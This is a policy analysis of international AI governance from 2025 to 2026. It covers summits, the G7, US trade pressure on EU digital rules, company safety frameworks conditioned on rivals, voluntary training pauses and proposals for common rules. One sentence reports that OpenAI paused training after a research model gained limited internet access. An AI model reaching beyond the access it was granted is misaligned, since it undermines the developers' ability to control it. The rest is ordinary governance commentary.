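About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. At the summit, Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety", and the Trump administration opposed the kind of international governance that the declaration supported.

Britain gave almost the opposite reason. Its government said the declaration did too little to clarify how countries should govern AI and did not deal with the harder questions about national security. A spokesperson for the prime minister claimed not to know the American position. But an unnamed Labour MP told the Guardian that Britain had little choice except to follow the United States. The MP also worried that American companies might stop working with the AI Safety Institute if Britain seemed too restrictive.

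That worry was reasonable because the institute relied on companies to volunteer their models for testing. Without a law requiring access, a host country has to stay on good terms with the companies it wants to examine. Weak rules in the companies' home country add to the problem because that government does not make them cooperate either.

A few days after the summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Kraus notes that this could be seen as mostly a rebranding, but the institute also dropped bias and free speech, which it had promised in 2023 to study. The United States renamed its institute only in June, so Britain was not copying the American change, though it may have been anticipating what the new administration wanted to hear.

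Washington had little influence on the declaration's content. France hosted the summit and had decided before Trump's election to emphasise investment. Kraus traces the French position to late 2023, when France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation of general-purpose models. Eighteen months earlier, France had proposed adding such models to the AI Act. In between, French founders had started Mistral, and Cédric O, a co-founder and former French minister, warned that the Act could kill the company.

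France worried about competition from American companies while the American government was becoming stricter. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests. Fear of American competition can therefore weaken support for safety rules even when American regulation is getting tighter.

### The G7 without "safety"

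Kraus found that the word "safety" did not appear in the G7's *Statement on AI for Prosperity*, which the leaders of seven rich democracies issued in Canada in June 2025. The few concerns about AI that the leaders raised were the strain on power grids and the risk that some people and countries would be left out. In a code of conduct agreed two years earlier, the G7 had asked developers to test for biological threats and invest in cybersecurity.

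American influence is easier to establish at the G7, which agrees its statements by consensus, so the United States can keep out any wording it dislikes. The Trump administration has criticised "vague 'codes of conduct' that promote cultural agendas" and is suspicious of talk of AI safety. But Canada chose the summit's theme, and its own minister had just announced a turn away from regulation.

The United States had previously raised the G7's standards. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said the G7's 2023 code was "built heavily upon" promises that American companies had made to that White House. The United States had more influence over the leading companies than any other government, so it could spread its own preferences through the G7, first towards caution and then away from it.

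The practical loss was small, because neither document was binding and the 2025 statement did not cancel the 2023 code. Leading AI companies also pledged at the 2024 Munich Security Conference to limit AI's risks to elections. That pledge expired at the end of the year, and nobody proposed a replacement at the 2025 conference.

### Trade threats

The Trump administration has repeatedly threatened countries that regulate American technology companies. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to prepare tariffs and other measures against foreign digital taxes and rules that he considered discriminatory. His administration also lobbied against parts of the EU's AI Act while the EU was implementing it.

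Such threats can work quickly. On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies, and Canada abandoned the tax two days later. But a tax on foreign companies is easy to give up, and Canada depends on the American market far more than the EU does.

The EU made some concessions in its joint statement with the United States in August 2025. It promised not to charge internet companies fees for using European networks, agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. The statement contained no promise to change the AI Act.

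A few days later Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that kept digital rules he disliked. In November the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that the EU could get lower steel tariffs if it changed its digital rules. In December American trade officials named European companies they might penalise in return, including Mistral. The EU had already fined American companies under its laws on online content and competition, and the threats mostly concerned those laws rather than the AI Act.

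The EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models on schedule in August 2026 and has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. Any American effort to get the EU to drop those rules has so far failed. Fear of American retaliation may still help explain why the Commission has not fined anyone yet, but the reason may also be that its power to impose fines is new.

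ITIF, the Washington think tank that has criticised the AI Act, gives the strongest version of the American complaint. Its *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* argues that allies' rules handicap the companies competing with China. It reports that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act, equivalent to a year's work by 355 full-time engineers. American companies have paid 83 percent of all GDPR fines, although they provide only 10 percent of the EU's imports of information and communications services.

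Compliance does take time that engineers could spend on something else. But almost all of these figures concern competition and privacy law, so they are weak evidence of what AI safety rules cost. Comparing fines with imports is also misleading, because the biggest American companies serve Europeans largely through subsidiaries in Ireland. ITIF says Chinese companies face no comparable burden at home, but China requires many public chatbots to pass a government review before launch. ITIF's argument would be stronger if it focused on enforcement, since none of the big Chinese developers has signed the EU's code of practice.

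### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies can relax their own promises much faster than governments can change laws. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, describes these voluntary commitments as the governance mechanism that actually operates for the most capable AI systems. Companies apply the commitments to models they sell worldwide, so when an American company weakens one, people in other countries are affected too.

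Several leading developers have made their safety promises depend on what rivals do. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

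The last condition limits the damage but ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of the least careful company with a comparable model. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 40 percent. If OpenAI judged that the rival had already created most of the danger, it could go down to 45 percent and still be more protective than the rival. In practice, OpenAI's judgement about the overall risk would be the main constraint.

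Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 had a looser condition. The company wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The same month, Meta set its risk thresholds according to whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a Meta model might not cross a threshold if a rival's model already made the same attack possible.

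OpenAI does not appear to have announced any reduction under its clause. It said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so the clause's wording may change.

Anthropic changed its promises more openly. In 2023 it committed to pausing the training of more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that making such commitments alone did not make sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also cited the federal government's lack of progress on safety and its new emphasis on competitiveness.

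This is the clearest evidence that light American regulation has weakened a safety commitment with effects abroad. A federal law binding all American developers would have removed much of Anthropic's stated reason for the change. The law would not have covered Chinese developers, however, and companies have an incentive to blame others for decisions that also benefit their business.

The clauses also weaken California's SB 53, which requires a company to follow its own framework. If the framework lets the company relax its safeguards when a rival does, doing so may not break the law.

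### Slowing down without a law

Some companies have also become more cautious without any new legal duty. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that developers had to slow down how quickly they made models more capable. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he promised to give outside evaluators desks, company laptops and the freedom to publish what they found. He also asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could legally coordinate on safety.

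Constantin points out that much of this had been binding in the EU since August 2025. Amodei did not mention Europe, which suggests that even a company that had signed the EU's code saw Washington as the government that could slow the industry down.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

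These pauses are evidence against the simplest version of a race to the bottom, in which no company dares to slow down before its rivals. But they were short. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other developers were still working. Anthropic would lose more ground in a longer pause, which is why Amodei wants permission to coordinate.

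Four days after Amodei's post, Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the president of the European Commission also supported a slowdown. The next day, Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) questioned whether Europe could bring one about. The EU can fine developers and restrict their models in Europe, but the computers that train the most capable models are mostly elsewhere.

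### Is deregulation self-defeating?

Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that governments gain nothing by sacrificing safety rules to win an AI race. The argument mainly concerns the United States and China, but it applies to any government tempted to follow them.

Abiri questions whether a country that deregulates can build a lasting lead, whether rules slow innovation, and whether a lead makes a country safer. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in 13 months, so a country that deregulated would be giving up lasting protection for an advantage of a few months. Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and expects deregulation to help hostile states and criminals because the same dangerous capabilities soon reach them.

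If all three objections are right, there is no prisoner's dilemma between governments. Each would do better with sensible rules whatever the others did, and would deregulate only because of a misunderstanding or the influence of companies. Abiri blames politicians and companies that benefit from the idea of a race.

There is good evidence that capabilities spread quickly, but it doesn't fully refute the argument for racing, because a government may believe that even a few months' lead would be decisive if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. The claim about investment is weaker as a general rule. In the banking studies, money flowed towards countries with reliable courts and strong rights for creditors but away from those with strict capital rules, so companies may welcome clear laws and still avoid expensive requirements.

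Abiri's argument about the collective effects of deregulation is stronger. If an American model helps someone attack hospitals, the victims may be in any country. But in a prisoner's dilemma, each government can know this and still prefer lax rules for itself. It would need some assurance that others will also be strict.

### Proposals for common rules

Canada has proposed an international body, the Technology Stability Board for AI, that might provide such assurance. In November 2026 campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to support it, according to Uuk. The proposal is a change for Canada, which had let its own AI bill lapse and hosted the G7 summit that left out safety. But a government can want strict rules for everybody even if it rejects them when they would bind only its own companies.

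The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009 to watch for dangers in the global financial system. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, used to chair it. The board can monitor risks and recommend standards, but it cannot force countries to adopt them. An AI version with the same powers could tell governments more about what developers were doing. But it would depend on countries choosing to comply, as do the bank capital standards, which the United States helped write and then did not apply on time.

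The EU has also renewed its push for a global agreement. According to a *Financial Times* report summarised by Uuk, Brussels hopes for a better reception now that the Democrats have won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections. Voter surveys suggested that worries about AI and data centres contributed to the result. Von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules but would take time. Virkkunen is pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and argues that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face often cross borders.

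European governments still have mixed aims. When EU leaders met in Dublin that month, they discussed how to boost Europe's AI industry and how to limit AI's risks (Euronews, *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit*, 2026). A day earlier, Euronews had reported that Europeans were resisting American plans for closer cooperation on Washington's terms (*Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance*, 2026).

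Trump remains president after the elections, so until January 2029 he can veto bills and will represent the United States at international summits. He wants a light national framework to replace state AI laws. The new Congress could hold hearings and refuse to override state laws, but it could not sign a global agreement.
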